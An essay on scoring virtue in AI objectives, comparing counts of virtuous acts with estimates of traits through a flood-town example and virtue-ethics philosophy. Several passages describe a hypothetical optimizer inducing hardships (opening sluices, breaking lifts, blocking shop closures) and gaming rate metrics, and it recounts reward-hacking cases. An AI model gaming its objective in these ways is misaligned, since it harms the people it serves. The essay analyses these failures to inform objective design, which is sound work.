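# Rewarding acts of virtue or estimating the underlying trait in AI objectives

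## Two ways to score virtue in an AI objective

In AI, an objective is the quantity that a system acts to increase. An objective that promotes virtues in people, such as courage, patience and honesty, needs a numerical measure of virtue. Two options are to count the virtuous acts people perform or to estimate how strongly they have the character traits behind those acts.

Suppose the council of a river town uses an AI system for much of the town's daily running, such as scheduling repairs, distributing relief and awarding grants, and also tells it to promote perseverance among residents. The river floods, and some shopkeepers shovel out the mud and reopen while others close for good. If the council told the system to count acts of perseverance, every reopened shop adds to the score, and a dry year adds nothing. If it told the system to estimate how persevering the residents are, a dry year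 may score as well as a flood year, because people can have the trait without ever needing it.

A system in charge of the flood bank should not have a reason to welcome floods, and estimating the trait may not remove that reason. The estimate depends on evidence, and a flood provides good evidence about who perseveres. The argument for estimating may therefore be weaker than it looks.

### Terms and a running example

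An *optimizer* is an AI system that chooses whatever actions it expects to score highest on its objective. (Real systems may follow their objectives less single-mindedly, but an incentive is easiest to see in a system that follows its objective completely.) An *act score* is an objective that gives credit for observed virtuous acts, while a *trait score* gives credit for the inferred strength of an underlying disposition. A *trial* is an occasion of real hardship or danger on which a person can persevere or give way. It is an *induced trial* if the optimizer causes it, or could have prevented it but lets it happen for the sake of its score. For example, the optimizer induces a trial if it opens a sluice above the town, or if it leaves a crack in the flood bank off the repair list because a flood would score well.

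The virtues discussed so far belong to the residents, but a separate line of research tries to give AI systems virtues of their own. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) treat a virtue as a stable habit in how an AI system picks its actions, and want to test whether the habit persists when incentives or partners change. They leave open how such a system should score anyone else's character.

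Suppose the optimizer initially assigns probability 0.6 to a resident being steadfast, meaning that she has the trait of perseverance. In a trial, a steadfast person perseveres with probability 0.9 and anyone else with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each trial also causes an amount of suffering *c*, measured on the same scale as the score so that one can be subtracted from the other. But *c* affects the optimizer's choices only if the designer includes it in the objective. An objective that scores only perseverance gives no weight to the suffering a flood causes.

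If a trial comes, the probability that she perseveres is 0.66. This is the sum of the probability that she is steadfast and perseveres (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54) and the probability that she is not steadfast but perseveres anyway (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). Suppose the act score gives one point for each act of perseverance. Before any subtraction for suffering, a trial then yields either one point or none, and its *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.66 points.

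The optimizer's *prior*, the probability it gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, is 0.6 here. Its *posterior* is the probability it gives to the same claim afterwards. If she perseveres, Bayes' rule divides the probability that she is steadfast and perseveres by the probability that she perseveres, which gives a posterior of 0.54 / 0.66, or about 0.82. If she gives way, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.34, or about 0.18. The simplest trait score gives credit equal to the optimizer's current probability that she is steadfast. Leaving *c* aside, the two objectives then compare as follows.

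| What happens | Probability, if there is a trial | Act score | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | – | 0 | 0.60 |
| She perseveres in a trial | 0.66 | 1 | 0.82 |
| She gives way in a trial | 0.34 | 0 | 0.18 |

### Why the trait needs an estimate

We have to estimate probabilities because we can't directly observe whether she is steadfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition that covers what a person notices, values and feels as well as what she does. Someone who deals fairly only for fear of exposure may behave just like an honest person but lacks the virtue. The entry therefore calls it "reckless" to attribute a virtue on the basis of one observed action, or even a series of similar actions, especially when the observer doesn't know the person's reasons. It also treats virtue as a matter of degree, so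 the example simplifies by dividing people into the steadfast and everyone else.

An object can have a disposition it never shows, as a fragile glass does if it sits unbroken on a shelf for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) says that nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems ever to be necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. The entry also collects cases in which the obvious test misleads. A fragile glass inside thick packing survives a blow. A styrofoam dish, which is not fragile, ends up in pieces after being struck because someone nearby hates the noise it makes and tears it apart. Philosophers disagree about what these cases prove, but similar ones come up all the time when measuring a trait. A steadfast shopkeeper with pneumonia may not reopen, which is one reason the example uses 0.9 rather than 1. A shopkeeper without the trait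 may reopen because her bank leaves her no choice, which is one reason it uses 0.3 rather than 0.

Cases that philosophers call "finkish" are harder. For example, a device attached to a dead electrical wire might make it live the moment a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire finds a current, even though it was dead until the test. If floods can make people steadfast or break them, a flood may be a test of this kind, and what the optimizer sees afterwards is no longer good evidence of what the person was like before. The running example initially assumes that a trial reveals the trait without altering it.

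Calm conditions are also a problem, because they may reveal little about a trait. According to trait activation theory, which *The Role of Grit in Organizational Performance During a Pandemic* applies to employees, a trait tends to show in conduct when the situation offers cues relevant to it. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* makes a related point about aggression by comparing situations to test questions. A situation with very little provocation is like a question almost nobody passes, because almost nobody reacts aggressively, while one with a great deal of provocation is like a question many people pass. Questions at either extreme distinguish poorly between people.

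Perseverance presumably works in much the same way. The optimizer gets the most information from intermediate hardship, where some people carry on and others do not. Nearly every shopkeeper opens on an ordinary day, steadfast or not, and almost none can open after a flood that destroys the whole street.

To see roughly how little a calm day shows, suppose that a steadfast resident gets through her work that day with probability 0.99 and anyone else with probability 0.98 (again, invented figures). A good day then raises the optimizer's probability that she is steadfast from 0.6 to about 0.602. It would take around 108 good days to move the estimate as far as one trial in which she perseveres. Even that assumes each day is independent evidence, which is doubtful when the days are so alike.

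Estimating a trait assumes that the trait exists, and researchers dispute this for some qualities. *The validity of the residuals approach to measuring resilience* describes an emerging consensus in its field that resilience is a process of adapting to adversity rather than a fixed characteristic. By that definition, researchers can measure resilience only after adversity. A designer who used the definition could not estimate resilience in a resident with a sheltered life, so any resilience score would depend on the resident having faced hardship.

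### Four routes from hardship to a higher score

An objective can reward hardship in any of these ways:

- Credit for acts: a trial gives people an occasion to perform the acts that score.
- Information: a trial helps the optimizer learn who has the trait, and it can use that knowledge to make later choices that score higher.
- A pushed estimate: the optimizer arranges trials, or the evidence that comes out of them, so that its estimate of the trait goes up on average even if nobody's character has improved.
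- Change in the trait: hardship makes people more steadfast, and the score rises because the trait itself has grown.

### What exists today

The work described here includes flourishing benchmarks with "character" in their headings, some research proposals, and a body of psychological measurement that a trait score could draw on. None of these benchmarks or proposals is a deployed AI system that scores people's character. Social-credit schemes, school behaviour points and hiring software are a separate matter, and some of them may come closer.

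The benchmarks score the AI. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 language models across seven dimensions of a good life, including "Character and Virtue". The character questions included some with known answers, taken from a standard set of moral scenarios, and open ones in which an imaginary person asks what to do. Another language model graded the replies to the open questions. The average character score was 32 out of 100 on the questions with known answers and 87 on the open ones, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the method of scoring. Both figures describe the models' answers, not any person's conduct or character.

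The benchmark has since become a product. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) describes how Gloo, which builds data and AI tools for faith-based organizations, rates the major language models on the same seven categories, with an explicitly Christian version alongside the general one. In a sample criterion from Gloo's documentation, the judging model assesses whether a piece of advice promotes long-term character growth. This criterion is about as close as the benchmark gets to a person's character, and the model applies it by reading the advice. Finding out whether anyone who took the advice grew in character would require following people over time.

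Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose roughly that in *Positive Alignment*. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They criticize current evaluations for being largely confined to single questions and answers, and call for studies that follow users over time and track changes in their autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience. Resilience is awkward to track because, as noted above, it may not show until something goes wrong. Since such data are slow to gather, the group also suggests quicker measures, such as whether an AI system helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone next time. This is the closest thing to a trait score for people in the work covered here, and it is only a proposal. Laukkonen and colleagues also insist that users and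 communities decide for themselves which goals a system pursues on their behalf. The town council in the example has not met this condition. A more informal proposal, from an internet forum, would combine both kinds of score by tracking deeds and inferring character from their pattern.

Psychologists have estimated perseverance in people for years, though to measure it, not to give an AI system something to maximize. In *The validity of a game-based assessment of persistence*, Ventura and Shute (2013) had 154 students play a challenging physics game for about four hours, estimated each student's persistence from the time spent on solved and unsolved problems, and checked the result against an existing measure. In *The relationship between video game use and a performance-based measure of persistence*, Ventura and Shute used anagrams and riddles, and recorded how long people spent on the ones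 they failed to solve. Shute calls the in-game version "stealth assessment", and said in Education Week's *Video Game ‘Stealth Assessments’ Gauge Social Skills* (2014) that it treats failing and trying again as evidence of persistence. In *Measuring Mastery Behaviors at Scale*, Porter, Catalán Molina and colleagues (2020) tested a computer task for persistence, effort, resilience and challenge-seeking on 3,188 adolescents, and still describe such behaviours as hard to measure precisely.

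A hard anagram causes little suffering compared with a flood, but in each of these studies the researchers got their evidence about persistence by giving people problems difficult enough to give up on.

The alternative is to infer people's traits from what they say anyway. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested how well three language models could predict people's scores on a standard personality questionnaire from interview transcripts. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) is closer to the town's situation because it builds personality-style profiles from ordinary conversations between users and chatbots. The paper warns that these profiles can be inaccurate and are not reliable assessments of any individual, and it cautions against using the method to manipulate people or make consequential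 decisions about them. A system that used trait scores to allot grants and schedule flood repairs would be making such decisions.

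## Deciding whether the act or the trait is what matters

Before the council chooses how to measure perseverance, it has to decide why perseverance is good. The value may lie in residents actually persevering, in which case a town that never floods is missing something, or in their being people who would persevere if they had to, in which case nothing is lost in a dry year. Philosophers disagree about this, and about how much suffering a virtuous act could make up for. Both questions have practical consequences because an optimizer would turn whatever the designer assumes into policy.

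### Virtue asleep and virtue in use

The classic case for acts comes from Aristotle. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that happiness, by which he means the best life for a human being, can't simply be virtue, because a virtuous man could still "be asleep or be inactive all his life", and nobody would seriously call that man happy. A few chapters later he describes this as the difference between possessing something and using it. A person can have a trained capacity that produces nothing, but exercising it has to consist of acts. He adds that the crown at the Olympic games goes to people who compete, not to whoever is strongest.

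The sleeping man does have virtue, though. Aristotle is criticizing the man's life, not his character, and elsewhere in Book I he says we would choose virtue even if nothing came of it. So the passage gives more support to a council that wants residents' lives to go well, and thinks activity is part of that, than to one that mainly wants residents to be good people.

In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a generous person needs money to show their virtue, a courageous one needs strength, and a temperate one needs the freedom to indulge. Wishing to act justly proves little, because unjust people pretend to wish it too. A designer who read only this passage might conclude that the system should give people occasions to act virtuously. That would be fairly harmless for generosity, since it means giving people money, but for courage it would mean putting them in danger.

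Aristotle rules that out in the same book. He says that nobody arranges a war for the sake of fighting, and that anyone who set friends against each other to bring about battles would seem "a bloodthirsty villain". He is arguing that brave acts aim at something beyond themselves, as we make war in order to live in peace. Likewise, a shopkeeper by the river shovels out the mud to have a working shop, which she already had before the optimizer opened the sluice.

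A flood may be a loss even if we judge it by the activity it leads to. Aristotle says in Book I that great misfortunes bring pain and often get in the way of exercising our faculties, although a noble person will bear them calmly. A flood might produce a week of perseverance but prevent a month of teaching, baking and choir practice. A score that counts only perseverance would leave out those lost activities.

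### Imagined evils and real ones

Aristotle condemns the man who starts the battles, but he doesn't compare the value of the bravery with the harm. G. E. Moore does, in *The Ideal*, the final chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argues that some good states of mind, which he calls "mixed goods", have the thought of something bad as an essential part. Courage and compassion are two of his examples. To see that the bad object matters, he suggests imagining the same attitude directed at something good. If someone grimly endures a beautiful thing, or pities another person for enjoying what deserves to be enjoyed, the endurance or pity is no longer admirable.

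The bad thing doesn't have to exist, however. It is good to respond properly to Lear's sufferings even though they are imaginary. Moore grants in *The Ideal* that compassion for suffering that one rightly believes to be real is better than compassion for a character in a play, but the added value is never enough to make up for the suffering. Some invented figures illustrate the resulting order: 3 for the fitting attitude, 1 more when the evil is real and the person knows it, and 10 for the evil itself.

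| Situation | Total value |
|---|---|
| An imagined evil, met with a fitting attitude | 3 |
| No evil, real or imagined | 0 |
| A real evil, met with a fitting attitude | 3 + 1 − 10 = −6 |
| A real evil, met with indifference | −10 |

If a flood is coming whatever anyone does, the choice is between −6 and −10, and the council should help people to meet it well. Moore insists on this in *The Ideal*, and compares it to punishing a wrong that someone has already committed. If the flood is avoidable, the choice is between −6 and 0, and the council should avoid it. Moore uses the same reasoning against theodicies, which try to justify the existence of evil in a world that God made. (A soul-making theodicy, in which hardship causes people to develop good character, makes a different claim, because it treats the evil as a means to the good and not as part of it.)

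He also thinks that falsely believing an evil is real produces a worse state of mind than ordinary fiction does. By his standards, an optimizer that frightened the town with a hoax flood would therefore do worse than one that paid for a production of *King Lear*. Whether a hoax or a drill would provide useful evidence about anyone's character is a separate question.

The weak point is the value of 10 assigned to the evil. Moore gives no argument that a real evil always outweighs a fitting response to it, and says only that there seems no reason to doubt this claim. He admits that the response could in principle outweigh the evil, since he believes that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If the evil in the table were 2, a real evil met well would total +2, and a flood that people responded to well would be worth having. A designer who wants to rule this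 out needs a reason why the response can't outweigh the evil.

### Whether a response can be worth more than its object

The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposes such a reason as part of a general account of virtue. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka (2010) starts from some ordinary goods, such as pleasure and knowledge, and some ordinary evils, such as pain and false belief. Loving a good thing for itself is a further good, and so is hating an evil thing. Loving what is evil, or hating what is good, is a further evil. The account is *recursive*, meaning that its rules also apply to their own results. For example, if compassion is good, then being pleased by someone's compassion is good too.

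Attitudes should also be in proportion to their objects. If one person's pain is five times as intense as another's, it should ideally distress us five times as much. Hurka describes cowardice as a failure of proportion, in which someone cares more about avoiding a slight harm to himself now than about, for example, his country's independence long into the future. Perseverance seems to involve proportion too, if it means giving today's discomfort no more weight than it deserves.

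In *Value Theory*, Hurka adds to this account the comparative principle that a virtuous attitude always has less value than its object. Compassion for a pain can't be as good as the pain is bad, so having both can't be better than having neither. Likewise, it is better not to have a vicious impulse than to have one and be ashamed of it. On this principle, shrinking the evil in Moore's table from 10 to 2 would not help, because the fitting response would then be worth less than 2.

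Let *v* be the worth of one brave act and *c* the harm done by the trial that prompts it. In the running example, the resident has a 0.66 chance of persevering, so a trial is worth 0.66*v* − *c* on average. If *v* is below *c*, a trial has negative value even if she is certain to persevere. So if Hurka's principle guaranteed that *v* was below *c*, the designer could credit brave acts without creating an incentive for the optimizer to cause floods, provided that the objective includes *c*.

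The principle doesn't quite guarantee this. It compares the value of an attitude with the value of its object, and the suffering in a trial may not be that object. The neighbours' compassion is the easy case, because its object is the pain the flood causes. But the object of the shopkeeper's devotion is her shop. Suppose the shop is worth 10 units to the street and the week of digging it out causes suffering worth minus 3. Hurka supposes, for illustration, that an attitude might have as much as half its object's value, so her devotion could be worth 5. That is less than 10, as the principle requires, but more than enough to outweigh the suffering. If she succeeds, the street has its shop back and is 2 units better off than if there had been no flood.

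Hurka accepts that virtuously pursuing ten units of pleasure for someone else can have more value than one unit of pleasure for oneself. His principle limits the value of a virtue only relative to the value of that virtue's own object.

Someone could reasonably reply that the hardship is also an object of her attitude, since she is enduring it, and that her endurance can't be worth more than the hardship is bad. Moore does list the endurance of one's own pain among his examples. But then the answer depends on which object we choose, and a designer can't rely on an optimizer to select the one that gives the desired answer.

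Another problem is that several people can respond to the same evil, so their responses together can outweigh it. If three neighbours each feel compassion for one injured man, and each response is worth half as much as the injury is bad, the three together are worth one and a half times the injury. A flood that makes the national news could have millions of sympathizers. Because the principle applies to one attitude at a time, it doesn't rule out the absurd conclusion that the coverage makes the flood worthwhile. The designer would have to make sure that the total credit arising from a trial stays below the total harm the trial causes.

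A smaller difficulty is that compassion is usually painful. On Hurka's account, a neighbour's sympathetic pain is both good, as a way of hating an evil, and evil, as pain. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, finds this inelegant because recursive definitions normally keep their starting cases separate from the cases their rules generate. He shows how to rewrite the account so that no pain falls under both. Hurka has a good argument that the pain is bad, which is that we sometimes hide our injuries from friends to spare them the pain of sympathizing. Hiller responds with another version, in which sympathetic pain is simply evil, and suggests that it only seems good because it tends to come with good things such as helping. The designer doesn't need to settle the logic, because Hurka's observation about friends is reason enough to include the neighbours' distress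 in *c*, whatever credit their compassion earns.

### Ranking virtue above any amount of pleasure

So far *v* and *c* have been quantities that one can trade against each other. W. D. Ross thought that virtue and pleasure could not be traded this way, since "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross’s Theories of the Right and the Good*, takes the ranking to cover pain as well, so that no amount of avoided suffering can make up for a loss of virtue.

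If a designer put this ranking into an objective that counts brave acts, any *v* above zero would outweigh any *c*. A 0.66 chance of one act of perseverance, or even a 0.01 chance, would justify a flood of any size.

Ross had two arguments for ranking virtue infinitely above pleasure, and Skelton finds both unconvincing. One is that getting pleasure for ourselves rarely strikes us as a duty, while becoming better people often does. Skelton replies that even if this were true, it wouldn't show that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure. The claim is also much less plausible about pain, since we do seem to have a duty to prevent our own serious suffering. Skelton points out that Moore considered pain a far worse evil than pleasure is a good, so virtue might always outweigh pleasure without always outweighing pain.

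The other argument is that if pleasure and virtue were on one scale, a sufficiently intense pleasure in cruelty would be good on the whole, which Ross could not accept. Skelton replies, following Hurka, that each extra unit of pleasure may add less value than the one before, up to some ceiling. Even an enormous pleasure in someone's torture could then fail to outweigh the vice and the pain, so avoiding the conclusion Ross rejected would not require placing virtue above everything else.

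In later work Ross separated two senses of "good". Virtue is good in that it deserves admiration, and pleasure is good in that it is right to take satisfaction in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this distinction lets him say that pleasure is good in itself and also that virtue is always the greater good. Skelton repeats the philosopher David Phillips's question of why a difference in sense should make virtue the greater good when we are deciding what to produce, and it is hard to see how Ross could answer it.

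Two examples make ranking virtue infinitely high look less plausible. Skelton imagines someone who needs medicine to prevent a serious illness and could get it by lying to a person who has more than enough, though the lie would make the liar's character very slightly worse. Telling the lie seems fine. Hurka points out that on this ranking, a virtuous person in constant agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and his life would get worse if he became slightly less virtuous but went from agony to ecstasy.

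Ross worried that his view would seem ascetic. He answered that virtue tends to make people happy, and that people produce virtue more efficiently if they take breaks to enjoy themselves. Skelton objects that play matters to children for its own sake. An optimizer that followed Ross's answer literally would schedule children's play only to make them more efficient at producing virtue.

Ross presumably wouldn't have opened the sluice. His theory of right action includes a duty not to harm others, which is normally stronger than the duty to do good, and he thought we may not harm one person to prevent harm to two others. A system that adopted his ranking of virtue above any amount of pleasure but left out this duty would be more dangerous than anything he proposed. But Ross also allowed a large enough benefit to override the duty, and given his ranking, it's unclear what would stop a gain in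 virtue from always being large enough.

*Virtue is a Great Moral Good* gives a less extreme defence of virtue's importance. It argues, against Hurka, that the value of virtue is different from, and in some sense greater than, the value that consequentialists give to states of affairs. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their results are. If virtue's value is different in kind, it may be a mistake to add it up across a town, which would count equally against the act score and the trait score.

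### The luck of being tested

Ross also gives a direct argument for valuing traits, which one can accept without accepting his ranking. In *Moral Goodness*, a chapter of *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he starts from the claim that actions are morally good because of their motives. The same motive can be present when there is no opportunity to act on it. If the motive makes the action good, Ross argues, it must also be good when no action follows.

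He then extends the argument to character and, like Aristotle, uses sleeping people as his example. A selfish man and an unselfish man may seem identical while asleep, but they must differ somehow, or nothing would explain why they behave differently in the morning. So a habitually brave man is still brave while he sleeps, and Ross holds that his bravery is no less good then than when he is using it. On this view, a flood that only reveals a resident's perseverance does not change how good that trait is.

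The argument gives little support for the step from the trait's being real to its being good. A fragile glass differs from a tough one even while both are on the shelf, but neither deserves moral credit or blame. Ross considers a related worry that the sleeping men might differ only in the state of their bodies, in which case nothing morally good would last through the night. He replies that memory and remorse show that the self continues through sleep. That reply won't satisfy readers who think character is a state of the brain.

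Fairness is a better reason to care about traits, because an act score depends on how high above the river people live as well as on their character. For example, if two steadfast women each have a 0.9 chance of persevering in any trial, the one on a low street that has three trials in ten years averages 2.7 points, and the one on a hill that has none gets nothing. A neighbour without the trait, on a street that has four trials, averages 1.2 points. He scores higher than the steadfast woman on the hill, and would still do so on average if she had faced one trial, which would have earned her 0.9.

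Thomas Nagel discusses this kind of luck, usually called circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations a person faces. Michael Zimmerman has argued that someone who would freely have done what another person did, if the occasion had come, deserves as much praise or blame as that person, even though there is no act to praise or blame her for. If he is right, the two steadfast women deserve the same credit.

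This argument is about what people deserve, so it matters a great deal if the council awards grants by score. It matters less if the council only wants the town as a whole to become more virtuous and never uses the scores to compare residents. A trait score also depends on luck, because circumstances affect the evidence. The optimizer's estimate for the woman on the hill doesn't change. For an equally steadfast woman who faces a trial, the estimate rises if she perseveres and falls if pneumonia keeps her from reopening.

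Hurka also cares about what goes on inside people, but he thinks virtue belongs primarily to what someone wants and feels at a particular time. On his view, a virtuous trait is just a disposition to be in such states. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, object that an attitude can be passing and isolated, whereas a virtue is a complex state of a person's character. They add that Hurka could still explain why traits are valuable, as dispositions to have good attitudes. If Hurka is right, both scores measure slightly the wrong thing, since a shopkeeper who reopens only to spite a rival gets credit on the act score, and a kind woman in dreamless sleep gets credit on the trait score.

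### A town where nobody needs courage

The obvious objection to a trait score is that it can reach its maximum in a town where nobody ever does anything brave. Suppose engineers have permanently stopped the river from flooding. Every resident is steadfast, and the optimizer assigns that full probability, but no one ever faces a trial. Or suppose, much worse, that the optimizer keeps the whole town asleep. If Ross is right that sleepers keep their characters, the score doesn't change, even though everyone is now like Aristotle's man who has virtue but is inactive.

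The town with the tamed river may not have lost anything it should want back. A volunteer fire crew that never has a fire to put out is not a waste. Aristotle thinks it ridiculous to picture the gods nobly facing danger, yet he considers them the happiest of all beings. Moore would say that residents can get most of what is good about compassion and courage from watching plays. Only a real flood might supply the rest, such as the extra worth of responding to real suffering, but on Moore's view the flood's harm would outweigh that good.

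The residents would also have plenty to do. Hurka counts taking pleasure in another person's pleasure as a virtue, and that requires no misfortune. Aristotle says that a moderate supply of means is enough for acting well, and that private people seem to manage it more often than princes. Perseverance doesn't need a disaster either, since people learn the violin, restore old boats and finish dissertations. In his survey of theories of value, Hurka notes that writers on achievement often give special value to activities that are complex and challenging, and a challenge can be demanding without causing much suffering, particularly if the person chose it and can give it up. An objective could give credit for that kind of perseverance at little cost. (Whether someone who sticks with the violin would also stick with a flooded shop is another matter.)

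None of this answers the objection about the sleeping town. The residents have lost nearly everything that made their lives worth living, and a trait score gives no weight to that loss. The objection defeats an objective that contains only the trait, so the council would also have to count how residents' lives are going, including what they are able to do. But someone can prefer a measure of character to a count of brave deeds without believing that only character matters. Counting how residents' lives are going also gives the optimizer no new reason to open the sluice, because the residents can get their lives back by waking up.

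## How scoring acts rewards creating occasions for them

Suppose the council decides that acts of perseverance matter in themselves, or that acts are easier to observe than character. It still has to turn them into a score. It could count the acts, or divide the count by the number of trials to get a rate. It could give each resident credit for only her first act of perseverance. It could also ignore perseverance and deduct points whenever a resident gives way.

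To compare these, suppose an act of perseverance is worth 2 points (*v* = 2), each trial causes 1 point of suffering (*c* = 1), and the council included the suffering in the objective. Under the rate, a perfect record is worth 2 points and a resident who has had no trials gets 0. Under the penalty, each failure subtracts 2 points. The table gives the expected change in the optimizer's score when it puts one resident through a trial, after subtracting her suffering.

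| Score | First trial | Another trial, if she persevered | Another trial, if she gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of acts | +0.32 | +0.58 | −0.19 |
| Rate of trials met well | +0.32 | −1.21 | −0.59 |
| First act only | +0.32 | −1.00 | −0.19 |
| Penalty for giving way | −1.68 | −1.42 | −2.19 |

The 0.32 is 0.66 × 2 − 1. If she persevered in the last trial, the optimizer starts the next one from a posterior of 0.82, which gives her a 0.79 chance of persevering again. If she gave way, it starts from 0.18, and her chance of persevering is 0.41.

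### Counting acts

A flood reaches people regardless of how virtuous they are, so one that reaches 1,000 residents adds 320 points on average. Each additional flood adds another 320, as long as the residents stay and the floods don't change their character. The scoring therefore rewards the optimizer for causing as many floods as it can.

The optimizer can score even higher with trials that target individual residents, such as a delayed grant or a cancelled permit. Another trial gains 0.58 points if the resident persevered last time and loses 0.19 if she gave way. So the optimizer keeps imposing trials on the residents who persevered and leaves the others alone.

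Lowering *v* removes the incentive to cause hardship only if *v* is small compared with every hardship that could count as a trial. Hurka's comparative principle might suggest making each act worth no more than the suffering. Setting *v* to 1 does this for floods, so no flood is worth causing, but smaller hardships still can be. Suppose the lift in a block of flats breaks, which causes each resident 0.05 points of suffering, and residents who climb the stairs with their shopping get credit for perseverance. If 66% of them do, each breakdown adds a net 0.61 points per resident, and the optimizer could cause one every morning.

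The designer might respond by making the credit proportional to the hardship, so that *v* = *kc* for some number *k*. A trial is then worth (0.66*k* − 1)*c*. For an average resident, no trial is worth causing unless *k* is above about 1.52, and then every trial is. A trial twice as severe is then worth twice as much, at least until it becomes so severe that few people can persevere. No choice of *k* gives moderate hardship the highest score. For a resident the optimizer has identified as steadfast, the threshold is lower, about 1.11.

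### Scoring the rate

Scoring by rate removes the reward for accumulating more acts. If all trials are alike, the expected rate is 0.66 after one trial or a hundred, and each additional trial only adds suffering. With the figures in the table, the optimizer stops after one trial.

But the optimizer still chooses the trials, and it can choose easy ones. If an ordinary working day counts as a trial, the expected rate is about 0.99, because nearly everyone passes. The optimizer can also choose the people, since a resident known to be steadfast has an expected rate of 0.9 even in a flood. A school could raise its pass rate in the same two ways, by setting an easier exam or by deciding who sits it.

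When trials differ in difficulty, their number matters again. Suppose a bad flood hits 100 shopkeepers and 66 reopen. If the optimizer then adds 900 easy trials, the overall rate rises from 0.66 to about 0.95, which hides how many shopkeepers failed to reopen after the flood.

The optimizer can also raise the score by choosing when to stop the trials. Suppose each resident has her own rate of persevering, and the optimizer gives everyone one trial and then a second to those who gave way. Leaving suffering aside, the average recorded rate is 0.73 instead of 0.66, although nobody has become more steadfast. The average rises because those who persevered the first time keep a perfect record, with no second trial in which they might give way.

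The score assigned to a resident who has had no trials may matter more than any of this. Her rate is zero divided by zero, so someone has to choose a value. If it is 0, she scores the same as someone who has always given in, and the optimizer has a reason to test everyone at least once. If it is 1, no trial can raise her score, and the optimizer has a reason to prevent all trials.

Values in between can remove the incentive for floods without removing it for easier trials. A flood gains 0.32 points compared with a value of 0, and a perfect record scores 2 points, so any value above 0.16 removes the incentive for floods. But an easy trial that causes only 0.05 points of suffering gains about 1.92 points, and removing the incentive for that would take a value above 0.96. The town's average rate of 0.66, which seems a neutral choice, would stop the floods, but the broken lifts might continue.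 Programmers often return zero to avoid a division error, which in this objective would give the optimizer a reason to flood the town.

### Crediting only the first act

If each resident can earn credit only once, a first trial is worth 1.32 points and causes 1 point of suffering, so the optimizer puts her through it. If she perseveres, a second trial would earn nothing. If she gives way, her chance of succeeding next time is 0.41, so a second trial would be worth 0.81 points, less than the suffering it would cause. Either way, the optimizer stops after one trial. Newcomers and children growing up could each earn credit for a first act, so the optimizer would still induce some trials, but far fewer than if every act counted.

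This good result depends on each trial causing enough suffering. If *c* is 0.5 instead of 1, the expected 0.81 points exceed it and the optimizer puts her through another trial. Further failures lower the probability that she is steadfast, but even someone without the trait perseveres with probability 0.3. That is worth 0.6 points, still more than *c*, so the optimizer continues until she succeeds. On average, it takes 1.1 trials to get an act of perseverance from a steadfast person and 3.3 from anyone else. So when trials are mild enough, crediting only the first act concentrates hardship on the people who bear it badly, whereas counting every act concentrates it on those who bear it well.

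*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that language models write for other AI systems. It notes that giving a bonus for a milestone only once stops a system from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which course of action the system prefers. Bonuses at every step are worse, because they can reward a system for dragging out a task.

### Penalizing failure

With a penalty for failure, the expected failures in a trial lower the optimizer's score by 0.68 points, before counting any suffering. The optimizer therefore has no incentive to cause floods and a strong incentive to mend the flood bank, which is what the council wanted.

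People can give up on ordinary activities as well as during floods. Suppose a violin course would benefit a resident by 0.5 points and cause no suffering, and she has a 0.34 chance of dropping out. The expected penalty for dropping out is 0.68 points, so her place on the course is worth 0.5 − 0.68 = −0.18 points, and the optimizer would keep her from enrolling. For someone known to be steadfast, the expected penalty is only 0.2 points, so the place is worth 0.3 points and she may enrol. The town would therefore offer violin lessons only to people who had already proved that they don't quit, and would give nobody else a chance to prove it.

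The optimizer could also reduce failures by making it harder to give up, for example by refusing every application from a shopkeeper to close a business.

Adding a penalty for failure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an act of perseverance still earns 2 points and each failure loses *w* points. For an average resident, causing trials stops being worthwhile once *w* is above 0.94. For someone who is certainly steadfast, *w* has to be above 8, because she fails too rarely for a smaller penalty to matter much. But at *w* = 8, the expected penalty for an average resident is 2.72 points, which would outweigh the benefit of nearly any course, job or hobby she might quit.

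### Going in circles

Counting virtuous acts rewards an optimizer for creating occasions for them, because it can repeat the same cycle. Suppose a flood closes a town's shops and the shopkeepers reopen them. The shops are open again, as they were before the flood, but the reopening has raised the score, so the optimizer can raise it further by causing another flood.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cleaning system scored by how much dirt it cleans up. A clever system will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The textbook recommends measuring "how clean the floor is" instead, but notes that this is harder than weighing the dirt. The council is similarly tempted to count reopened shops because that is easier than assessing character.

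Course slides from the University of Minnesota use a similar example to argue that a performance measure should describe the environment and not the agent. That rule is too weak for the town, because the residents and their acts are already part of the optimizer's environment, and counting the acts still rewards the loop. A score rewards the loop when it gives credit for an event, which can happen again, rather than for the condition things are in.

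This happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm were training a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. To speed up the learning, they gave it extra reward for making progress towards the goal. The system learned to ride in circles, because it got the extra reward each time it rode towards the goal and no penalty when it rode away.

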